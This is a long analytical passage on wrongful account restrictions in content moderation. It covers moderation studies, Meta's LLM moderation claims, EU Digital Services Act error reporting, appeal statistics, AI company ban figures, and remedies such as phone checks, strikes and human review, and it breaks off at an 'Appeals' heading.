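The best evidence on what a threshold does comes from comparing cases just above it with cases just below. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) makes this comparison for Facebook comments. One of the three researchers worked at Meta. The data cover 412 million comments that adults in the US wrote in English between June and August 2022.

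Facebook gave each comment a score for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they chose to display all comments. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter. It also blocked commenters who had already broken the rules recently from posting for 24 hours.

A comment that scores a hair above the deletion threshold is much like one that scores a hair below, so chance more or less decides which of them Facebook deletes. Any sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably an effect of the deletion. Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. Here the threshold was not absolute, because user reports could lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment and other systems could protect a high-scoring one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version:

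effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors just above it later write an average of 0.06 fewer rule-breaking comments than authors just below it. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer rule-breaking comments.

| | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
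|---|---|---|
| **First-time offenders, next 7 days** | | |
| Comments written | 13 | −4.6 |
| Comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| **Threads with 20 or fewer comments** | | |
| Further comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Further comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that in the week after Facebook deleted a comment, first-time offenders broke the rules about half as often and wrote about a third fewer comments. Over 28 days, the number of comments they wrote was no longer clearly different from normal, but they still had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.29). The drop was similar for repeat offenders, at 0.28. In short threads, rule-breaking fell even among people whose own comments Facebook had left alone, but there was no significant effect in longer threads.

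Hiding a comment had no measurable effect, plausibly because people may never find out that Facebook hid their comment, whereas they get a warning when it deletes one.

This makes false negatives somewhat more harmful. For every 1,000 borderline comments by first-time offenders that Facebook hid instead of deleting, those users posted about 117 more comments in the following week that it had to hide or delete. A platform that raises its threshold leaves the original comments up and also loses the deterrent effect of deleting them.

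The study doesn't show that deleting borderline comments is good for the people who wrote them, or that those comments broke the rules. It didn't measure how many of the deletions were mistakes. It treats whatever Facebook's systems hid or deleted as rule-breaking, so someone who was warned for joking about strangling her brother, and then avoided such jokes for a month, would count as a success. Some of the improvement may come from people learning which words to avoid. The drop in commenting during the first week also includes harmless comments that people would otherwise have written. The results apply only to the 2022 thresholds for one policy in one country.

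### Claims for language models

Meta now hopes to improve the trade-off itself by replacing older classifiers and much human review with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In early 2025 it was already using them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of the human review queue. In a later test, LLMs beat both Meta's existing automation and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

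Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests on posts soliciting sex, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If both numbers come from the same posts, no change of threshold could explain them. Meta says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys a model only after it has consistently done better than the current method.

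The overall gain is smaller. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Meta spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He was responding to complaints about wrongful bans, and said Meta's older tools had issued the five bans that reporters asked about. Both figures come from internal tests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

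The claim's implications for innocent users depend on what "mistakes" means. Suppose a test sample contains 1,500 violations, and human staff remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. The staff miss the other 600 violations. An LLM that catches 10% more violations finds 990 and misses 510.

| | Human staff | LLM, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | LLM, if "mistakes" means all errors |
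|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 600 | 510 | 510 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 99 |
| All errors | 700 | 597 | 609 |

The LLM is better than the staff either way, but how much it helps wrongly banned users depends on which errors the spokesman meant. If he meant wrongful removals, 13 of the 100 wronged users benefit. If he meant all errors, the 13% reduction could come almost entirely from catching violations that staff had missed, with only one of those users benefiting.

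To check the claim, an outsider would need that definition and the results on a random sample of live content, including posts that no system had flagged. The labels would have to come from people who didn't know what the staff or the LLM had decided. According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model trained this way could learn the reviewers' habitual errors, and a test that treats reviewers' decisions as correct would not reveal them. The results would also need to be broken down by language and type of violation, with accounts reported separately from posts, since a model could judge photos well and still be bad at deciding whether to ban the accounts that posted them.

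Results from before deployment are not enough either. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, which an earlier test would not have shown. Heise online reports that some Meta employees think the company is introducing LLMs too quickly and with inadequate measures of performance, and say the models have blocked harmless content. Meta rejects this criticism. By mid-2026 the LLMs had taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers.

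Meta's plan to use AI in measuring prevalence makes independent labels more important. If Meta uses similar models to remove abuse and to estimate how much remains, any type of abusive post that both misclassify as harmless will stay up and go uncounted. Meta has not said how similar the two sets of models are.

### Why a better classifier can wrong more people

A platform can use a better classifier to wrongly restrict fewer accounts, catch more abuse, or do some of each. Suppose the example platform considers both kinds of error equally harmful. With the old classifier, it should choose the strict threshold, which produces 419,800 errors in total, compared with 595,000 at the loose one. With the new classifier, it should choose the loose threshold, which produces 199,000 errors, compared with 309,900 at the strict one. The platform would then restrict 99,000 legitimate users instead of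 19,800, even though the new classifier is better in every respect and its threshold is set correctly.

The other ways of choosing a threshold can have the same result. The new classifier's loose setting has a precision of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it meets both the precision floor of 85% and the false positive cap of 0.1% discussed earlier. A platform that uses either rule to catch as much abuse as possible would switch to it. A fixed error budget keeps the harm from growing, but better predictions won't reduce that harm if the system uses up whatever budget they free, as PRO does.

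Better detection of nudity on Facebook may have mainly increased enforcement rather than reduced mistakes. Meta says that LLMs closed gaps in enforcement and helped reduce the prevalence of nudity from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, about one in ten of Facebook's removals were still wrong. That share covers all of Facebook's policies, so removals for nudity could have become more accurate without visibly changing it.

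Cheaper review can also increase the number of decisions. If an LLM makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but the platform makes 30% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by about 13%. Meta says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Speakers of the added languages should get better protection from scams and abuse, but some will face wrongful removals in places where Meta previously enforced very little.

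A company can instead give users the benefit. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the AI company released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers it knew would block many legitimate biology questions, because misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut those blocks by about 85%, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from a looser standard.

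Part of any improvement in a classifier will be lost after launch, because engineers test it on abuse designed to get past the old classifier, and abusers then adapt to the new one. Meta says its new approach can adapt to changing slang and to coded language for drug sales, and an LLM that uses context should be harder to fool than a list of banned words. But if dealers switch to phrases that gardeners also use, the platform again has to choose between missing some dealers and restricting some gardeners.

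## How many accounts are wrongly restricted, and how can anyone tell?

The best public figures on moderation mistakes cover posts rather than accounts. Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the second half of 2025, but its published error estimates cover only the content it removed. Meta says its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, has recommended that Facebook publish how many profiles, pages and accounts it restricts and why. The Board has also agreed to review, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts. Anyone who wants an error rate for accounts has to estimate it from figures on posts, from appeals and from a few unusual disclosures.

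### Meta's estimate for posts

To estimate precision, Meta's reviewers recheck a sample of removed posts and label each one as breaking the rules or not. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company then multiplies the share of mistakes by the number of removals for each kind of violation and adds up the results.

The separate calculations matter because error rates differ between categories. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million items for spam, 8% of them wrongly, and 8 million for violence and incitement, 25% of them wrongly. That makes 24 million wrongful removals for spam and 2 million for violence and incitement. Applying the spam error rate to both categories would give only 640,000 for violence and incitement, less than a third of the true number. When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader group, so its estimates for rare violations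 are probably the least reliable.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| False positives, third quarter of 2025 | about 36.5 million | about 16.2 million |
| Precision, mid-2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The percentages come from Meta and the counts from Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The two are consistent, since if just under 10% of Facebook's removals were wrong, 36.5 million mistakes imply a little over 365 million removals, which is plausible for a service that removed 366 million items for spam in the first quarter of that year. Together, the two networks wrongly removed roughly 570,000 items a day.

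Meta describes the same mistakes as about 1 in 10 removals and as fewer than 1 in 1,000 posts. Both figures are true because the company removed less than 1% of everything people posted, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The first figure is one minus precision. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that are wrongly removed, and the second figure is close to it because nearly all posts are legitimate.

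Even a tiny error rate per post can add up for one person. Meta counts "hundreds of billions" of posts a quarter. If that means 200 billion, about 1 in 4,000 posts was wrongly removed, and someone who posts 1,000 items a year would have a 22% chance of losing at least one by mistake. But errors are not spread evenly, so most people's risk is lower and a few people's is much higher.

A quarterly average also hides short failures. Meta says its rate of mistakes held steady in late 2025, apart from a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period". If false positives had doubled for one of the quarter's 13 weeks, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 8%.

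### What the labels can get wrong

Careless labelling tends to make a good system look worse. Suppose 5% of removals are mistakes and reviewers mislabel 3% of removals at random. They correctly label 4.85% of removals as mistakes but also wrongly label 2.85% as mistakes, so the measured error share is 7.7%. A shared misunderstanding of the rules makes the system look better than it is. If reviewers mistake a certain joke for a threat and the classifier also labels it as one, every wrongful removal of that joke counts as correct. Meta uses extra reviewers to catch slips, but they work from the same rules.

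The figures cover decisions by both people and software. In the European Union, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement. Meta says the measurement covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions, so some are missing.

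### From wrong removals to wrong bans

The share of actions against posts that are mistaken can't be applied to account bans. If a platform bans anyone with three strikes, and a tenth of strikes are mistakes that occur independently, only one banned user in 1,000 would have done nothing wrong. But 27% would have at least one undeserved strike, and would still have their accounts without it.

Mistaken strikes against the same user are unlikely to be independent. A comedian whose style the classifier tends to mislabel will keep collecting undeserved strikes, so more than one banned user in 1,000 would be wholly innocent. Other bans, such as those for fake accounts, are based mainly on behaviour rather than posts, and a classifier that uses thousands of behavioural signals may be far more accurate than one that classifies a sentence. So 10% could be too high or too low an estimate for accounts.

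### What appeals reveal

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, nearly 50 million. The 165 million contested decisions include those about posts as well as accounts.

Appeals alone can't show how often platforms make mistakes, because they leave out the restrictions that nobody appealed. Suppose a platform restricts 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of the owners appeal, and the platform reverses 40% of those 50,000 decisions. Those reversals confirm 20,000 errors, but the true total depends almost entirely on the 950,000 restrictions that nobody reviewed.

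| Share of unappealed restrictions that were wrong | Total errors | Share of all restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 29,500 | 3% |
| 5% | 67,500 | 6.8% |
| 40% | 400,000 | 40% |

The table assumes that the platform decided every appeal correctly. The reversal rate is 40% in every row. The rows with low figures are more likely to be right than the last one because innocent people are more likely to appeal, as happened with YouTube's removals in 2020. But some innocent people never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or have already opened another account.

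Reversal rates on appeal differ so much between companies that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the largest services reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. It's hard to believe that SHEIN gets nearly everything wrong, and some of its sellers may get a listing restored by supplying a missing document. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so hopeless appeals may be lowering its rate. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

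The reversal rate is better thought of as a measure of the appeals that people choose to make, although Maynard calls it the nearest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. The rate also depends on how appeals are counted. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* gives an approval rate of 42% for users' appeals, but excluding duplicates raises it to 47%.

### Using appeals as a floor

Appeals can still put a lower bound on the number of mistakes a platform made. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turn this into a test a platform could run on its existing records. All three work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical.

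Take a defined group of D removals. Let R be the number that the platform reversed on appeal and F the unknown number that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then R ≤ F. It doesn't matter that people who appeal are unusual, because the mistakes nobody appealed can only make F larger. Some reversals may be undeserved, so the paper allows for a share ε of them:

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

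Now suppose the platform has promised in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It has broken the promise if

(1 − ε) × R / D > 0.03

In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. It has kept its promise only if at least 17,000 of those reversals (36%) were undeserved. Once genuine reversals pass 30,000, the platform has broken its promise, and any appeals still to come can't change that.

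The conclusion depends on several conditions.

- Each reversal must belong to a removal in the group, and count once. A reversal in July may concern a removal in May, so a platform can't just divide July's reversals by July's removals.
- The second decision must rest on the same evidence, rules and standard as the original. If the owner of a hijacked account proves who she is, that is new evidence and the reversal doesn't count.
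- The records must leave out bulk restorations, such as those after a faulty update, unless each one corrects a removal in the group under these conditions.
- The target must apply to this group and predate the results.

Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records would be the most likely reason for an alarm, so a platform should check those before blaming its classifier.

A platform can pass a test that limits reversals to 3% of removals even if many of its decisions are wrong. If only 2% of removals are open to appeal, reversals can never exceed the limit. A platform could also pass by refusing more appeals. Reviewers who misunderstand a rule in the same way the classifier misapplies it will uphold its mistakes, keeping reversals low.

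Checking whether reversals exceed the limit on wrong removals found by the platform's own audit can reveal a faulty audit or faulty records. Detecting a bad classifier that the audit measures correctly requires a target set beforehand. Suppose an audit finds that at most 2.5% of a million removals were wrong, and the platform reverses 15,000. That is below the limit of 25,000, so there is no alarm. If the classifier then gets much worse, the next audit might correctly put the limit at 11%, while reversals rise to 75,000. There would still be no alarm, because the new limit is 110,000.

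The same logic sets an upper limit on recall. If a platform removes a million posts, and later takes down 140,000 others that it missed and users reported, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, so its recall can't be above 88%.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy and error rates, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. A 2024 regulation added a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must also explain how they calculated these figures.

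But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law never defines accuracy. A platform could call a decision accurate unless it was overturned. In the example with 1,000,000 restrictions and 20,000 reversals, that gives an accuracy of 98%, and the platform could reach 100% by rejecting every appeal. The law also doesn't require platforms to commit to an accuracy target.

As described earlier, when abuse is rare, a system that does nothing scores well on accuracy in the ordinary sense. In its first report in the common format, which covers the second half of 2025, Facebook gives its automated removals an accuracy of 100%, but a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these first reports from eight social networks.

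Those numbers are compatible. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, so that a system that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. At a recall of 52%, Facebook would remove 520 of the rule-breaking posts and miss 480. At a precision of 96%, it would also remove about 22 posts that break no rules. Those 502 errors in a million posts give an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

The three measures together also reveal something that the platforms don't state, which is how much abuse was in the material they tested. With r for recall and q for precision, each abusive item produces on average 1 − r misses and r × (1 − q) / q wrongful removals. The share of abusive items, b, is therefore

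b = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − r) + r × (1 − q) / q)

The last column below applies this formula to the platforms' figures. It is approximate because several platforms rounded theirs.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
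| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the videos it tested broke its rules, which is far too high a share for TikTok as a whole. TikTok, X and Pinterest probably tested their systems on material already under suspicion, while Facebook and YouTube used something closer to ordinary posts, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. YouTube's system for users' content is 98.9% accurate even though it catches only about one violation in 670, which is barely different from having no system. Snapchat reports a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, which together imply an accuracy of at least 89%, whatever the mix of content. Its reported accuracy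 is lower than that, so the three figures can't all describe the same decisions. They may be averages over different countries or systems.

Precision is the most useful of the three for a wrongly restricted user, but it also depends on what a platform includes. Instagram's 97% implies that 3% of automated removals in the EU were wrong. Meta's worldwide figure implies that up to 13% of all Instagram removals in the third quarter, part of the same half-year, could have been wrong. Some of the gap may come from human decisions or from countries where Meta's systems work less well, but Meta's published figures don't show how much.

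### Reports that don't match

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send a record of each restriction to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared that database with the reports, counting actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. The two totals should be about equal.

| | Records in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million |
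| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 20 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million |
| X | none | 21 million |

All eight platforms had problems. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down their accuracy figures by country instead of by language, and Pinterest didn't break them down at all. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether these discrepancies come from mistakes or from different readings of the rules.

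They make it easy to draw false conclusions. After 15.4 million complaints, TikTok reversed 46% of the disputed decisions, or about 7.1 million. That is 2.8% of the actions in its report and 4.2% of those in the database, while its stated precision implies that only 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. These figures don't establish that TikTok admitted more mistakes than it says it made, because the complaints may include decisions by human moderators, and some may come from people who wanted TikTok to remove a post that it left up. Some also concern decisions from before July. Agarwal and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, and it shows why outsiders can't yet run their test.

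*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the database also has no field to show that a restriction applies to an account, so platforms file these cases under "other" and explain them in free text. Trujillo and colleagues found that 75% of Facebook's records and 86% of Instagram's were account actions filed this way, which works out at roughly 138 million and 46 million in six months. Most of Meta's restrictions in the EU are therefore of a type for which it publishes no error rate.

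### An outside look at suspensions

Since June 2025, people in the EU have been able to challenge account suspensions through Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 were within its scope, but it had been able to examine the evidence and reach a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those.

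The centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, but in most cases it got nothing, or something of little use such as the user's profile description. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content. The request itself may also be a problem, because most of the suspensions were for breaking rules about accounts. If a platform suspends someone for a pattern of friend requests, there may be no offending post to send.

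The 35% can't be generalised to all suspensions, because it covers only people determined enough to go to an outside body, and only cases for which the platform produced evidence. If platforms find it easier to produce evidence for sound decisions, 35% is too low even for the 5,000. The centre also doesn't accept disputes over hacked accounts or impersonation, where mistaken identity is a particular risk.

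When a platform sends Appeals Centre Europe nothing, the centre normally decides for the user by default. Maynard finds that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions across the EU in late 2025 went against the platform, and asks whether this is because the strongest cases reach that stage or because platforms review their own decisions too leniently. Defaults probably explain much of it. Of about 10,300 decisions of all kinds that the centre made in its reporting year, 88% went against the platform, but the figure was 59% where the centre saw the content.

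### Bans by AI companies

Companies that run AI chatbots also ban people, such as for trying to use the system in a scam. Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals, which is more than most social networks do for accounts. The newest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the oldest are in its *Platform Security* (2025).

| | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
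|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have begun banning people on weaker evidence or become more generous on appeal. It may also be banning people for different reasons. In August 2025 it described bans for breaking its usage policy, and on the July 2026 page it also mentions its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves.

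Based on the last row, at least about 0.37% of bans in early 2026 were mistakes, if the reversals were deserved. Some of those appeals will have been against bans from 2025, but too few to change the figure much. The table can't give an upper limit because it contains no information about the 96.5% of banned users who didn't appeal.

OpenAI discloses less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* (2026) counts government requests and child safety reports but gives no worldwide number of bans or appeals. It links to separate EU reports, whose suspension counts are hard to interpret. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and counts two actions over one piece of content separately. The suspension total therefore includes people who never lost access.

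Some wrongful suspensions may never appear in appeal figures. On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some users. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that the incident lasted less than three hours. OpenAI restored the accounts itself but didn't say how many it had suspended.

### The range that the evidence allows

Very little of this evidence measures accounts directly, and the pieces that do concern different systems.

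| Evidence | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans, early 2026 | at least 0.4% |
| Accounts that Facebook's DEC classifier labelled abusive, over a month | at most 3% |
| Accounts that entered Meta's PRO experiments as suspected scrapers | about 10% |
| Suspensions that Appeals Centre Europe could examine | 35% |

For bulk detection of fake and spam accounts, the best-supported error share is between a few tenths of a percent and 3%. The 3% comes from a strong classifier several years ago, using labels from Facebook's own reviewers, so weaker systems could easily do worse. The 10% refers to errors in flagging accounts as suspicious, before the platform had chosen a response, and many of those users may have faced only a warning or a CAPTCHA. For bans that depend on judging what someone said, the figures for posts make 10% plausible, but no public evidence sets a firm upper limit.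 The 35% comes from a small, unusual group and shouldn't be included in an overall estimate.

Facebook took 138 million actions against accounts in the EU in six months. If 0.4% were mistakes, they would have affected about 550,000 people, or one in every 475 of its monthly users there. An error rate of 3% would have affected 4.1 million people, or one in 63, and a rate of 10% would have affected one in 19. The 10% rate seems too high to have gone largely unnoticed, though some actions may have been mild and others may have affected the same person twice.

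A platform could get a much better estimate with relatively little work. To measure an error share of around 3% to within half a percentage point, it would need to review a random sample of about 4,500 restricted accounts, less than a quarter of the number that Facebook's staff labelled each day while evaluating DEC. Getting labels that outsiders can trust is harder, because only the platform holds the evidence. Tessa and colleagues propose that regulators and approved researchers use their right of access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to compare what platforms report with the platforms' own data. If that access covered a random sample of restricted accounts, they could also use it to estimate the missing error rate.

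## How can a wrongful restriction be made milder or undone?

The total harm from false positives is roughly their number multiplied by the average harm of each. Classifiers and thresholds determine the number. A platform can reduce the average harm without changing either, by choosing responses that an innocent person can get past or reverse.

The loose threshold on the example platform restricts 495,000 legitimate users. If the platform bans each of them for 30 days, they lose a total of 14.9 million days of use. If it instead locks each account until the owner enters a code from a text message, and 95% of legitimate users do so within five minutes, the other 24,750 stay locked out for the 30 days. The total loss falls by 95%, to about 744,000 days, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

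Some abusers will enter the code too. If a tenth do, 90,000 abusive accounts stay active in addition to the 100,000 that the classifier missed. The total of 190,000 is still less than half of the 400,000 that the strict threshold would miss.

A milder response is worth using on more people. Suppose a platform thinks that banning a legitimate user is nine times as bad as missing an abuser, so it bans only when the probability of abuse reaches 90%. If a phone check does a twentieth as much harm to a legitimate user as a ban and stops nine tenths of abusers, it is worth using whenever that probability exceeds a third. Using the check instead of a ban would mean that fewer people lose their accounts, but many more would have to pass the check to keep them.

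### Checks, holds and partial limits

Most soft actions collect a signal that the classifier lacked. A CAPTCHA takes an honest user a few seconds, but spammers can pay people or use software to solve it. A phone check is harder to pass in bulk because phone numbers cost money. A temporary hold requires nothing from the user and gives a human reviewer time to look at the case, but the user may have to wait hours or days.

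A platform can also limit only the features that abusers want. Google's help page *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* explains that people who choose not to verify themselves can keep using their accounts without the features most open to abuse, and may get those features back over time. Under a rule like this, the student with the petition might be unable to send friend requests for a few days but could still read and answer messages.

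People without a suitable phone can't pass a phone check. According to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain services*, verification requires a mobile device, and some options are unavailable for some accounts, devices and regions.

Phone checks by text message also attract abuse. Commsrisk, a website about the telecoms industry, describes bots that open accounts only to make platforms send codes, because the companies that carry the messages earn money from each one. It also says that the heavy use of text messages for passwords has fed a criminal trade in SIM swaps, in which a thief gets a victim's number moved to another SIM card. The thief can then pass a phone check that the real owner fails. Slashdot's *Google To Eliminate SMS Authentication in Gmail, Implement QR Codes* reports that in 2025 Google said it wanted to stop using text messages to authenticate Gmail users, partly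 because of "rampant, global SMS abuse".

### A wrongly disabled Google account

In November 2026 Google turned to text messages to fix a problem with wrongful suspensions. On 28 November a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI tools.

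Google restored the account within a day and said that the suspension "was a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI use. Its automated systems look for signs of hijacking and abuse. The company acknowledged that they produce false positives in rare cases, but didn't say how rare.

The automatic notice accused Noah of breaking the rules with an account created by a bot. InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) reports that he later said the account had been inactive for a long time before he activated a free trial he had received as a gift. A thief who takes over a forgotten account might leave much the same traces, so this looks like an error caused by overlap between honest and abusive behaviour.

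Google promised to make text-message verification much more widely available from 1 December, so that more people could unlock their own accounts immediately instead of waiting for a manual appeal. InternetUA notes that this won't work in every case and advises users to keep a confirmed number on file. Google also said that people who misuse Antigravity or its Gemini AI service normally get a warning and then lose access only to that service.

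Limiting a restriction to one service protects a user only if other services don't depend on that service. During the same weekend, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, though people who shared his post, including Elon Musk, described it that way.

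A partial limit can also be too weak. If a thief has taken over an account, blocking only the coding app leaves the thief with access to the owner's email, including password-reset messages from other websites. Google therefore has a good reason to lock the whole account when it suspects hijacking, but a full lock makes it more important that the owner can get back in quickly. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and the attention of someone at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only an appeal form.

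### Strikes and graduated penalties

A strike system lets a platform be wrong about one post without taking away the account. In Meta's system, as the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes it, a first strike usually brings only a warning, and further strikes bring restrictions and eventually a permanent ban. Severe violations have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year, and most violations bring no strike if the post is more than 90 days old.

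Letting strikes expire can prevent many wrongful bans. At the error rate estimated earlier from Meta's figures, someone who posts 1,000 items a year would have one wrongly removed about every four years. Suppose each wrongful removal brings a strike that is never reversed, and three strikes mean a ban. This person's chance of being wrongly banned within ten years would be 46% if strikes never expired, but about 5% if they expired after a year.

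The calculation treats mistakes as independent. If the classifier misjudged a comedian's jokes ten times as often, the chance of three undeserved strikes in a single year would be 46%, so letting strikes expire would help much less.

The drawback of strikes is that abusers can break the rules repeatedly before they are banned. Under a three-strike rule, a spammer with 1,000 disposable accounts could publish 2,000 spam posts before losing any account. Platforms therefore ban users immediately for some violations, such as running fake accounts or posting sexual images of children, so strikes don't protect users who are wrongly accused of them. Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child exploitation content they had never posted. The Board didn't check their claims, but anyone who was innocent had less protection against this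 accusation than against a minor one.

### Human review before a ban

A platform can also have a person check each flagged account before banning it. At the loose threshold, the example platform flags 1,395,000 accounts, 900,000 of them abusive and 495,000 legitimate. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of the legitimate accounts and 5% of the abusive ones, and each review takes three minutes. The table also shows what happens if reviewers check only the accounts between the loose and strict thresholds and let the system ban the rest.

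| | No review | Review every flagged account | Review only those between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | 0 | 1,395,000 | 775,200 |
| Hours of work | 0 | 69,750 | 38,760 |
| Legitimate accounts banned | 495,000 | 49,500 | 67,320 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 100,000 | 145,000 | 115,000 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 94.5% | 92.9% |

Reviewing everything takes about 70,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 44 full-time staff, and prevents nine tenths of the wrongful bans. But most of that benefit comes from the accounts between the thresholds, where each hour of review saves 11 legitimate users. Also reviewing the highest-scoring accounts takes another 31,000 hours, saves 17,820 legitimate users and releases 30,000 abusers. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the platform would do better not to review the highest-scoring accounts, even if review cost nothing.

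That conclusion depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly cleared only 1% of abusive accounts, reviewing the highest scores would save 17,820 legitimate users and release 6,000 abusers. The review might then be worth the money, especially for bans that do unusual harm.

The platform also has to decide what the flagged accounts can do while they await review. If they stay active, the spammers among them keep posting. If the platform puts them on hold, 495,000 legitimate users have to wait, and 44 reviewers would need a year to reach the last of them. Finishing within a week would take about 2,000 reviewers.

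Review doesn't help wrongly restricted users if reviewers routinely confirm every flag. Because 97% of accounts above the strict threshold are abusive, a hurried reviewer who did this would nearly always be right but would clear no one. Even a careful reviewer can't distinguish the student from a spammer using only the signals the classifier used.

### Appeals

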